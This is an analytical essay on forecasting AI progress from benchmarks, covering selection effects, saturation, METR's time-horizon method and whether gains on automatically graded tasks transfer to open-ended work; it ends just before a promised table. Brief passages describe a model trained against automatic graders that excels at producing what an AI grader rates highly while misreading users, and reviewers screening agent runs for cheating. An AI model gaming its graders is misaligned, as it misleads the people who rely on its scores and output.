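Differences in an ability may not show up in benchmark data until models improve, as happened with competition mathematics. Even GPT-4 solved almost none of the mock AIME problems, so an analysis of models up to early 2023 would have found almost no variation in scores on that test and therefore no sign of a separate dimension. Once reasoning models began to solve the problems, scores spread out and correlated with scores on other benchmarks. The earlier analysis could not have predicted how long this would take.

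An ability can also go unnoticed because nobody has tested it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models picture puzzles of the kind used in intelligence tests, and the scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. They compared at most ten models, so the true correlation could easily be above 0.5. Their full set of new tests, which also covered tracking hidden objects and adapting to changed rules, had a correlation of 0.86 with the same average. A test of an unusual ability can turn out to measure a new dimension or the general factor, and we can't tell which beforehand from existing scores.

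A single factor can therefore fit the data even if every current model shares the same weakness. For that weakness to show up in the analysis, evaluators need a test on which models' scores differ at least slightly. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so grading them pass or fail would produce only zeros. Grades that separated poor designs from hopeless ones would produce some variation, and researchers could then check whether it followed the general factor.

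## How tasks come to be measured and when they stop being informative

When test makers choose tasks, they consider what each one costs to grade, how hard it is for current models and who will pay for the results. The measured tasks are therefore not a random sample of all the work AI might do, and they differ systematically from the unmeasured ones. These differences are called selection effects.

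A selection effect can bias a forecaster's estimate of AI's current ability, its rate of progress, or both. Suppose benchmarks overstate AI's average ability by 10 points every year. A forecaster who trusts them will overestimate AI's ability but get the yearly rise right. If the overstatement instead grows from 10 points to 20, the forecaster will also overestimate the rise by 10 points, because that part of it comes from the choice of tests. Evidence that scores are too high therefore does not by itself show that progress is slower than it looks.

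### Tasks that are cheap to grade

Most benchmarks consist of questions that a program can mark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review, examined 445 benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match with an answer key, and 40.7% used no other method. Only 13.0% used human ratings, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

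This preference for tasks that are easy to grade biases forecasts towards dates that are too early, because developers can also easily train models on such tasks. The gap between AI performance on these tasks and on others may be growing as developers rely more on this kind of training, which would make the measured trend too steep as well.

Automatic grading also makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements, as METR acknowledges in a passage that Witkin quotes. METR's original tasks also involved no other agents, and very few of them punished mistakes. Each of these differences probably makes the tasks easier than the real work they resemble.

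The format of a test can affect how models rank. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same design, such as multiple-choice questions, sometimes ranked models more similarly than benchmarks on the same subject did. Some of the correlation between tests may therefore come from their format. If so, the general factor that researchers find in short-answer tests is weaker evidence about how well models do work that has no short answer.

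Test makers also save money on finding questions. In Bean and colleagues' review, 12.3% of the benchmarks took all their questions from readily available data. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic manageable by hand, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle the larger numbers of ordinary calculations.

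The review's percentages are approximate, since reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately well. The review also ends in 2024, so it misses most tests of AI agents. Some newer tests do use human graders. In Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work on 240 freelance projects, which took people 28.9 hours on average. But Scale AI left out projects that involve physical labor, direct contact with the client or long-term evaluation, which shows that a test with human graders can still omit the work that would take longest to judge.

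### Tasks chosen for their difficulty

A test maker who wants to compare models needs tasks that some of them can do and others can't. Choosing only these tasks makes progress look faster than it is across all work. Imagine 100 kinds of work, of which AI does 30 perfectly, does 20 correctly half the time and can't do the other 50 at all. Its average success rate is 40%. The test maker uses only the 20 in the middle, because models would all score the same on the other 80. If next year's models succeed at those 20 kinds 90% of the time and nothing else changes, the benchmark score rises by 40 points but the average over all the work rises by only 8.

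Evaluators may then replace the 20 tasks with new ones at which AI has just begun to succeed. The next chart will be as steep as the last, no matter how much work AI still can't do at all. The bias in the measured level of ability is harder to predict, because leaving out work that AI can't do at all makes it look more able, while leaving out work it has mastered makes it look less able.

Some test makers go further and keep only tasks that a current model fails. Suppose a model answers 80% of a large pool of questions correctly, and the test maker keeps the 20% it got wrong. The model scores 0% on the test, which badly understates its ability and would lead a forecaster to expect abilities to arrive later. A second, equally good model whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's would score 80%. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the jump would be smaller, but part of the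 early rise in scores on such a test can come from how the test maker chose the questions rather than from better models.

AI companies pay well for tasks like these, mainly to use in training. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, pays them an average of $111 an hour. The experts write medical cases, legal questions and mathematics problems hard enough that a model gets them wrong, then correct its answers. Predicting what will be hard enough is difficult. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who does similar work for Surge AI, describes writing problems he was convinced no model would solve for two years, which the latest ChatGPT then answered within half an hour.

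### Which scores developers publish

Developers run many more tests than they announce, and they can choose the ones that make their model look good. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single announcement. Even the most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

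In 36 cases, a developer also scored its own model on a benchmark it had wholly or partly created, and about half of these benchmarks dated from 2025. Descriptions of the same benchmark varied too. LiveCodeBench was designed to test coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under different abilities, such as reasoning. A forecaster who relies on these labels could count the same result as evidence of two abilities.

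The study shows how much freedom developers have, but it doesn't compare published scores with unpublished ones. Even an honest developer would overstate ability somewhat by picking the best results. Suppose a developer runs ten tests, each with a random error of about 3 points, and publishes the three scores that are highest relative to the model's true ability. Those scores will be about 3 points too high on average. Readers often can't tell whether a lead of this size is real, since only 16.0% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

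Selective publication makes AI's present level look too high. It makes the trend look too steep only if developers become more selective over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that the bias is small for the leading models, because estimated abilities were only slightly higher on benchmarks that developers had reported than on those they hadn't.

### Training towards published tests

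Training a model towards a published test can raise the model's score more than it improves the wider skill, which also biases forecasts towards dates that are too early. The best check is to write new tasks of the same kind and keep them secret. Mercor did this for GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work.

| Model | Published GDPval tasks | Mercor's unpublished tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
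| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 points |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 points |

All five models scored 13 to 27 points lower on the unpublished tasks. Mercor's tasks may simply be harder, and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that published tests aren't enough. Greater difficulty alone would not so easily explain why Fable 5 went from last place to first. Some developers may have trained their models more closely on tasks like the published ones, though the graders may also have had different preferences. The results are a good reason to distrust the published ranking, but they don't show how much of the drop comes from training.

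When a model does better on public tasks than on private ones, it may have seen the public tasks in training, or they may happen to suit it, and it is hard to tell which. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Leaving them out made little difference to most models' time horizons at 50% success, but it cut the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. METR traced the drop to high scores on RE-Bench, which it thinks the model earned legitimately.

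### Which occupations the tests cover

In October 2026, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 benchmarks with the US government's list of 923 occupations and the 18,797 tasks they involve. A language model matched each benchmark item to the tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if it had at least five matching items. Only 924 tasks, about 5%, were covered, and they belonged to 208 occupations.

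| Group of occupations | Occupations with at least one covered task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. The company also makes money by filling such gaps. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), which announces a $750 million funding round for Mercor, says the company supplies AI developers and other companies with expert data and evaluations. Mercor admits that its method tends to understate coverage. It left out saturated benchmarks, limited how many it used for each group of occupations, and included only tests in which AI has to carry out the work rather than answer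 questions about it. Physical work, which most such tests can't cover, also accounts for many of the hours.

The concentration on a few fields is better established than the 90% figure. *AI Agents for Human Work*, an academic project, used another set of tests and similarly found that agent benchmarks focus on programming, although 92.4% of people work in other fields. Even tests that cover more of the economy are selective. GDPval covers nine large sectors and, according to Epoch AI, only the five highest-earning occupations in each that people do mainly on computers.

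This selection mostly biases forecasts about the whole economy towards dates that are too early. Mercor found that benchmarks were more likely to cover tasks that researchers had already judged suitable for language models. AI probably does better on those tasks than on a random sample of work.

But some jobs without tests may be no harder for AI than jobs with them. Benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks well but barely cover the tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks, though researchers judged all three jobs about equally suitable for AI. Test makers seem to have favored lawyers because the profession earns more in total. Mercor's map measures only how well benchmarks cover each job, not how well AI can do it. A forecaster who assumes that AI can't do a job because nobody has tested it would predict too late a date for when AI can.

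### How benchmarks saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks that are in wide use. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score anyone could expect. To measure this, they compared the gap between the first and fifth models with the random error in their scores. If *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub> are the two scores and the benchmark has *n* questions, their index is

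$$S=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s_1-s_5)^2}{E^2}\right),\qquad E^2=\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}$$

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. On a benchmark with 400 questions where the first model scores 90% and the fifth 86%, the index is 0.86. Akhtar and colleagues classify benchmarks with an index of 0.7 or higher as highly saturated, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

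The count of 29 saturated benchmarks depends on the square root of *n* in the formula. Statisticians would normally divide by *n* itself, but the researchers didn't want the number of questions to dominate the result. Their choice treats 400 questions as if there were only 20. With all 400 counted, the index in the example would be 0.05, which is low, so the usual formula would have classed fewer benchmarks as saturated.

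The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can be high when all the leading models are stuck at a low score. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and admit that it is hard to distinguish from saturation in practice. Faulty questions make the two even harder to tell apart. Baack and colleagues cite a review in which the research organization FutureHouse found that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. If models levelled off near 70% on those questions, a forecaster could mistake the plateau for a limit on their ability, even though they might know all the chemistry and biology the exam asks for.

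The researchers then looked for features that protect a benchmark from saturation. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, although that difference by itself could be due to chance. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, which partly follows from the formula. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference.

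Hiding the test questions didn't reduce saturation either, but the evidence is weak because only 8 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of the public benchmarks were saturated, a standard test on the counts would find a significant difference only if none of the private ones were. Hiding questions stops models from memorizing the answers but not from learning the skill, so a private benchmark that saturates because models have learned the skill has worked as it should.

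Benchmarks written by experts lasted longer than those written by crowds of paid online workers, even among benchmarks of similar age. The crowd-written ones were older overall, though, so age may still explain part of the difference. Expert design also doesn't seem to protect a benchmark permanently. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, was one of the long-lasting examples, and models have since scored above 95% on its second version.

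### Upper and lower limits on ability

Saturation matters for safety because passing a test sets only a lower limit on a model's ability, which may be far higher. If the model fails a hard test, it may lack the ability the test requires, which would set an upper limit on what it can do.

If a model fails all of 30 similar tasks, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it would succeed at fewer than about 10% of such tasks. If it passes all 30, the evaluator can be equally confident that it would succeed at more than about 90%, but has learned little about harder tasks. Adding more tasks of the same difficulty won't show how hard a task the model can complete.

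AI companies have used upper limits on models' abilities to justify releasing them. A model that can't finish a day's engineering work almost certainly can't carry out a research project that takes many days of such work. This reasoning holds only if the dangerous task is at least as hard as the one the model failed. The evaluator must also have given the model suitable tools and enough computing power, because a failure under poor conditions is weak evidence of what the model could do under better ones.

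In April 2026 a METR researcher argued that evaluators were running out of tests that could rule out dangerous abilities. In early 2025 they could still point to several benchmarks that no model did well on. A year later, the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of METR's tasks, and Anthropic had fallen back on surveying its own employees. The researcher expected that by mid-2027, at the current pace, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out such abilities.

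Saturation affects forecasters and safety teams differently. A passed test is enough to show that AI has reached some level, so saturated benchmarks remain good evidence of what models can do. Showing that AI is still well short of a level requires a test that it fails, which makes this harder to show as tests saturate.

### The top of METR's task set

METR's software tasks illustrate the problem well because METR had already tried to extend them. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR released a larger set, but acknowledged even then, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new set as nearly saturated.

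As the blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out, a model's estimated time horizon depends mostly on the tasks it completes about half the time. For the strongest models, those are the longest tasks, and METR had few of them among its 228 tasks. Suppose a model passes 3 of 5 very long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 15% to 95%, so it might fail most such tasks or pass nearly all of them. If it passed 30 of 50, the interval would be 45% to 74%.

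Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of about 12 hours had a lopsided interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because there were plenty of shorter tasks to rule out a much lower horizon but few longer ones to rule out a much higher one. METR's David Rein warned that the figure was extremely noisy, as Understanding AI reported.

Errors in the task lengths add to the uncertainty and probably make the strongest models look better than they are. If a task recorded as 16 hours really takes a person 6, a model that completes it gets too much credit. METR estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, but it couldn't rule out a correction from zero to 60%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the recorded times are probably too long for experts in general, because the people METR timed knew less about each task than professionals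 know about their daily work. If the times are too long by the same factor for short and long tasks, every horizon is too high by that factor and the trend doesn't change.

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's tasks looked exhausted only because people focused on 50% success. He says the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement if one demands 80% or 95% success, as most employers would. He was responding to some commentators who thought that Anthropic's later Mythos model, with a horizon of about 16 hours, had broken METR's chart.

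He is right about forecasts of AI replacing workers, where reliability matters a great deal. A higher standard is less useful for ruling out danger, because someone who wants to misuse a model can try repeatedly. A model that succeeds at a harmful task 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

High reliability is also hard to measure. METR (2026) calculated that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths. A model that is 99% reliable would fail about 3 of them. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, they would cause another 6 failures, and the model would seem less than 99% reliable at every task length. METR's tasks are still hard enough to show improvement at 99% success, but evaluators would need far more tasks, with fewer faults, to measure it.

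### Whether harder tests will arrive in time

One reply is that evaluators can build harder tests whenever the answers matter enough. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says the shortage of long tasks is easy to fix because METR has the money to add more.

The cost does seem manageable for the industry. The METR researcher who warned about upper limits considered a set of 50 new tasks, each taking a person 32 hours. Having two people complete every task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At the average rate that Dagens PS gives for Mercor's experts, the hours alone would cost about $355,000. Either sum is tiny compared with the $750 million that Mercor raised in one funding round. But much of the money for hard tasks comes from developers who want to train on them, and a task is no longer a good independent test once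 a developer has trained on it.

Time is a more serious obstacle. Newsroom America reports that on METR's original chart, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. At that rate, if an evaluator takes eight months to write tasks four times as long as today's models can handle, the models will have caught up by the time the test is ready. An evaluator can pay more people to write many tasks at once, but that doesn't shorten the time a person needs to complete a six-month task.

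Something like this happened to MirrorCode, the software-rebuilding test that METR developed with Epoch AI. According to a reply from METR's side quoted in the blog post, models had partly saturated it before it was finished, and its tasks were less representative than the ones METR already had. Very long tasks that a program can grade tend to be unusual, such as copying existing software, so a test maker who wants both greater length and automatic grading may have to give up some realism.

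METR nevertheless produced a harder set by November 2026, about seven months after its researcher's warning. It avoided part of the cost by estimating, rather than timing, how long people would need for the longest tasks. On the new tasks that call for judgement, models designed no useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Those results set upper limits on the models' abilities, which the older tasks could no longer do.

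The reply is therefore partly right, since evaluators can still find tests that AI fails, especially if they are willing to pay human graders and look beyond programming. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who reported on the new tasks for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, state in the full title that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Each new test sets an upper limit only until models pass it, and if models keep improving at the recent pace, evaluators will have less and less time to write the next one.

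## Do gains on automatically graded tasks reach other work?

AI clearly does worse on work that is hard to grade than on tasks a program can check. Whether it is also improving more slowly on hard-to-grade work matters more to a forecaster. A forecaster can correct for a constant lag by adding a fixed delay, but if the lag keeps growing, the trend on checkable tasks gives little idea of when AI will master hard-to-grade work. Much of the debate has been about METR's time horizon, which forecasters extrapolate from tasks that take humans hours to tasks that take months and years.

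### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt software, machine learning and security tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who checked the task for faults.

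Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look through suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's time horizon. When the two are equal, the expression in brackets is 0 and the model succeeds half the time. The slope *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one day to two.

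Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points determine the whole curve, which has a slope of about 0.41 and implies that the model should succeed at about 71% of one-hour tasks. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is much too far from the data to trust but shows how gradually success falls with task length and how much the reported horizon depends on the chosen success rate.

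A time horizon describes how hard a task an AI system can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people. METR also counts only work that can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task.

On METR's older task set, the highest time horizon estimate was about 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and METR considers anything above that unreliable. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a work week on the harder set of November 2026, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. These figures are roughly consistent, since going from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.3 doublings, or a little under five months at that pace, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, about four months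 after the Mythos estimate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months.

### Whether length is the right quantity

Length explains only part of what makes a task hard for AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If only length mattered, it would have succeeded at each of these tasks about half the time.

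Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, doubts that time is a sensible common unit for difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Tasks can be hard because they need a lot of computation, because other people have to agree to something, or because nobody yet has the right idea. Scholl also asks whether we would have learned anything about Isaac Newton or James Watt from a "time horizon". A commenter thought this too strict a test. Working memory limits what people can do but might hardly matter for an AI system, so a measure could work for one and not the other.

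Scholl's second objection is that to write an automatic test, someone must already know exactly what counts as a solution, and often also how to measure partial progress. Problems that can be tested this way tend to be closer to existing knowledge and therefore easier, and they are also easier to train for. Forecasting transformative AI from METR's tasks seems to Scholl a bit like using Stone Age canoeing records to predict a moon landing. Scholl allows that some automatically testable problems are exceptions, including some famous open problems in mathematics, where AI has since done very well.

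METR had anticipated part of this in its original paper. Its researchers listed 16 features that make real work messier than test tasks, such as new situations, resources that can run out and coordination in real time. They gave every task longer than a few seconds one point for each feature it had. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

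METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. If that relationship held beyond the tasks METR tested, AI's success rate on a research paper would be 47 to 96 percentage points lower than on an average METR task of the same length, which for most lengths means close to zero. But AI improved at about the same pace on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

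This is one of the few direct comparisons of rates, and it supports the forecasters. One of the paper's authors pointed to these checks in reply to Scholl, who still considered them narrow. Scholl's objection is fair, because even METR's messiest tasks had automatic scoring, and none was as messy as writing a paper. The result shows that a moderate amount of mess lowers AI's success without slowing its progress, but it can't show the effect of a large amount.

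METR also tested AI on issues from its own software projects. Contractors took much longer to resolve these issues than the code's maintainers did, and AI's success rate matched what the contractors' times predicted. An eight-hour time horizon is therefore closer to eight hours of work by a capable newcomer than by a maintainer.

METR's curve may be exponential partly because the time people need grows exponentially with task difficulty. Suppose AI gains one unit of ability every four months. If each extra unit of difficulty doubles the time people need, the horizon doubles every four months, and if it triples the time, the horizon triples. If the time rose only in proportion to difficulty, the same AI progress would appear as a straight line. METR also averages only successful human attempts. When most people fail at a hard task, its recorded length comes from the few who were good or lucky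 enough to finish, so it may be too short.

This matters more for other work than for predicting when AI will complete longer software tasks, where human time is what the forecaster wants to know. In negotiation or scientific theory, for example, the time people need may grow quite differently with difficulty, so a doubling time measured on software doesn't automatically apply there.

### Time horizons in other fields

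METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to benchmarks from other fields, including science questions, mathematics contests, video understanding, computer use and self-driving cars. The benchmarks all had some information about how long people need or how well they do. Horizons grew roughly exponentially in most fields, but from very different levels. In a preliminary version, the horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about 100 times shorter than the others. The horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software were fairly close together.

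Time horizons also grew at different rates. They grew exceptionally fast in mathematics, but for Tesla's self-driving system they doubled only about 0.6 times a year, compared with 1.7 times for METR's software tasks. So there isn't one doubling time for everything AI does, even among tasks that are easy to score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

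AI systems started at a very low level in computer use, but the hundredfold gap was not a lasting limit. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* describes OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people a median of 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports that by September 2026 both models scored about 73% on the benchmark's second version. The two versions aren't directly comparable, and developers have strong commercial reasons to train for computer use, so these scores aren't clean evidence that skill spread from other tasks.

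All of these fields have clear scores, so the comparison tests whether progress extends across subjects but not whether it extends to work that people have to judge.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming lets researchers separate the effect of the grading method from that of the subject, because automatic tests and human reviewers can grade the same code. In August 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran the projects' own tests on the results. The code passed on 38% of the tasks. METR's staff then reviewed the work as a project's maintainers would, and found none that could be added to the project without changes. Even the code that worked had problems such as missing tests, thin documentation or poor style.

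With no successes in 18 tasks, the true success rate could still be as high as 15%. Some drop was also inevitable, because a reviewer who demands that every aspect be right applies a much higher standard than a test that checks only whether the code works. The study does show that a forecaster can't read a pass rate as the share of work an employer could use. It covers one model at one time, so it can't show whether that share rises with the pass rate.

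In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to measure how AI tools affect experienced software developers' speed. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

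*How to game the METR plot* gives a time horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the trial's participants mainly used. Someone who saw only that figure would hardly have predicted a slowdown, but the trial measured something different. A model can do an hour's work for a newcomer and still waste the time of an expert, who has to explain the task, wait for the result and correct it.

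METR's follow-up found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. On the same scale, the earlier study's 19% increase in task time is a speed-up of 0.84. The two studies had partly different participants, but together they suggest that gains reached everyday programming within about a year, though these gains were much smaller than the growth of the time horizon might suggest.

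The developers' mistaken impressions are a reason to distrust surveys on this question. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

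### Work that people grade

In the most direct recent test, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and had its staff grade the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

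The 17-point difference means a forecaster who knew only the index would have misjudged how useful these two models are to Epoch. One possible reason is that Astra often misunderstands what people want. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user is asking for. Training against automatic graders could produce this pattern.

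But a difference between two models released at about the same time is poor evidence about progress over time. Children of the same height can differ in weight by several kilograms, and they will all be heavier in two years. Each developer's next model could easily do better on both the index and Epoch's tasks.

The previous generation of models showed a similar split. On AA-Briefcase, a test of professional office work from the firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1662 and GPT-6 Astra scored 1562, according to Journal du Net. If these ratings follow the Elo scale used in chess, Fable's work would win about 64% of direct comparisons. On AutomationBench, which tests the automation of business processes, Astra led 41.4% to 31.4%. Both tests concern office work, so the split is not simply between a model that is better at benchmarks and one that is better at real jobs.

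Research is even harder to grade. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), a team from Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. The team then gave AI agents the questions, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

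The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' records. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their own automatic reviews had included many of the problems the experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats rather than trying something else. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

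The failures to backtrack and to spend the available money are more informative than the two rejections because they are harder to blame on the reviewers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem, and academic reviewers reject plenty of human papers too. These failures also fit Benson-Tilsen's view that training on short attempts leaves models weak at managing long ones.

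In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the researchers best known for this line of criticism, described with Rishi Bommasani a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They still expect AI's abilities to improve quickly. Their claim that the gap is growing is about rates of improvement, and two rejected papers from a single month can't support it.

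### Why a low score doesn't show that transfer has failed

Models usually score badly on a new test of open-ended work, partly because test makers look for tasks that are hard for current models. Scores would be low at first even if every gain on automatically graded tasks carried over in full, so low scores alone don't justify the conclusion critics sometimes draw, that those gains haven't carried over.

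Suppose models score 50% on an old test, and a new test has tasks that are 4 units harder on the scale of the S-shaped curve. Suppose also that ability on the old test rises by 1 unit a year. Ability on the new test then rises by 1 unit a year if transfer is full, but by only a quarter of a unit a year if transfer is weak.

| Year | Old test | New test, full transfer | New test, weak transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
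| 0 | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 73% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 3% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% | 4% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 5% |

The two cases are identical in year 0, so a single round of testing can't distinguish them. They are still hard to distinguish after one year, when a 50-task test would yield two or three successes with full transfer and about one with weak transfer. Comparing raw gains would also be misleading, because even with full transfer the old score rises by 23 points in the first year and the new score by 3.

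The same applies to METR's judgement tasks of November 2026, which showed a very low level of ability. A second round of testing could show whether that level is rising.

Time horizons make the difference between level and rate easier to see. Suppose AI has a horizon of 32 hours on checkable tasks and one hour on work that is hard to grade, and the first horizon doubles every four months. If the second doubles equally fast, it will reach 32 hours in 20 months, so the 32-fold difference in level amounts to a constant lag of 20 months. If it doubles only every eight months, it will take 40 months to reach 32 hours, and by then it will be 40 months behind.

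### Rates of improvement at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Because OpenAI has published figures for more than one date, they allow at least a rough comparison of rates of improvement.

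METR's formula converts these rates into approximate time horizons if we treat the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon comes to 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. These horizons are far shorter than the work week that GPT-6 Astra manages on METR's tasks. The growth is only somewhat slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, and with two data points for each date, the difference could easily be due to chance.

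At 80% success, however, the same calculation gives a horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. Success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattens the curve of success against task length and puts the 80% point at much shorter tasks. Naam bases much of the case against benchmark trends on 80% success. Naam's figures imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, compared with 26.7 hours for the best models on benchmark tasks. They also imply slow growth at OpenAI between June and October.

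A forecaster can therefore find fairly rapid progress or almost none at the same company, depending on the success rate chosen. The 80% figures matter more for unsupervised work, but they are less reliable. In the calculation here, they are well below the length of the shortest tasks in the data. Some of the tasks researchers hand over may also be impossible for any agent, for instance because the instructions omit something essential. If 15% are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80%. Naam's benchmark figure is also an estimate, based on scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because METR didn't measure those horizons directly.

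The choice of tasks also affects the trend. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The figures overstate AI's progress if researchers learned to hand over the work that agents do well, and understate it if they became more ambitious.

OpenAI's results vary even more by kind of work than by task length. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others from iXBT and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and it mixes broad categories with narrower ones.

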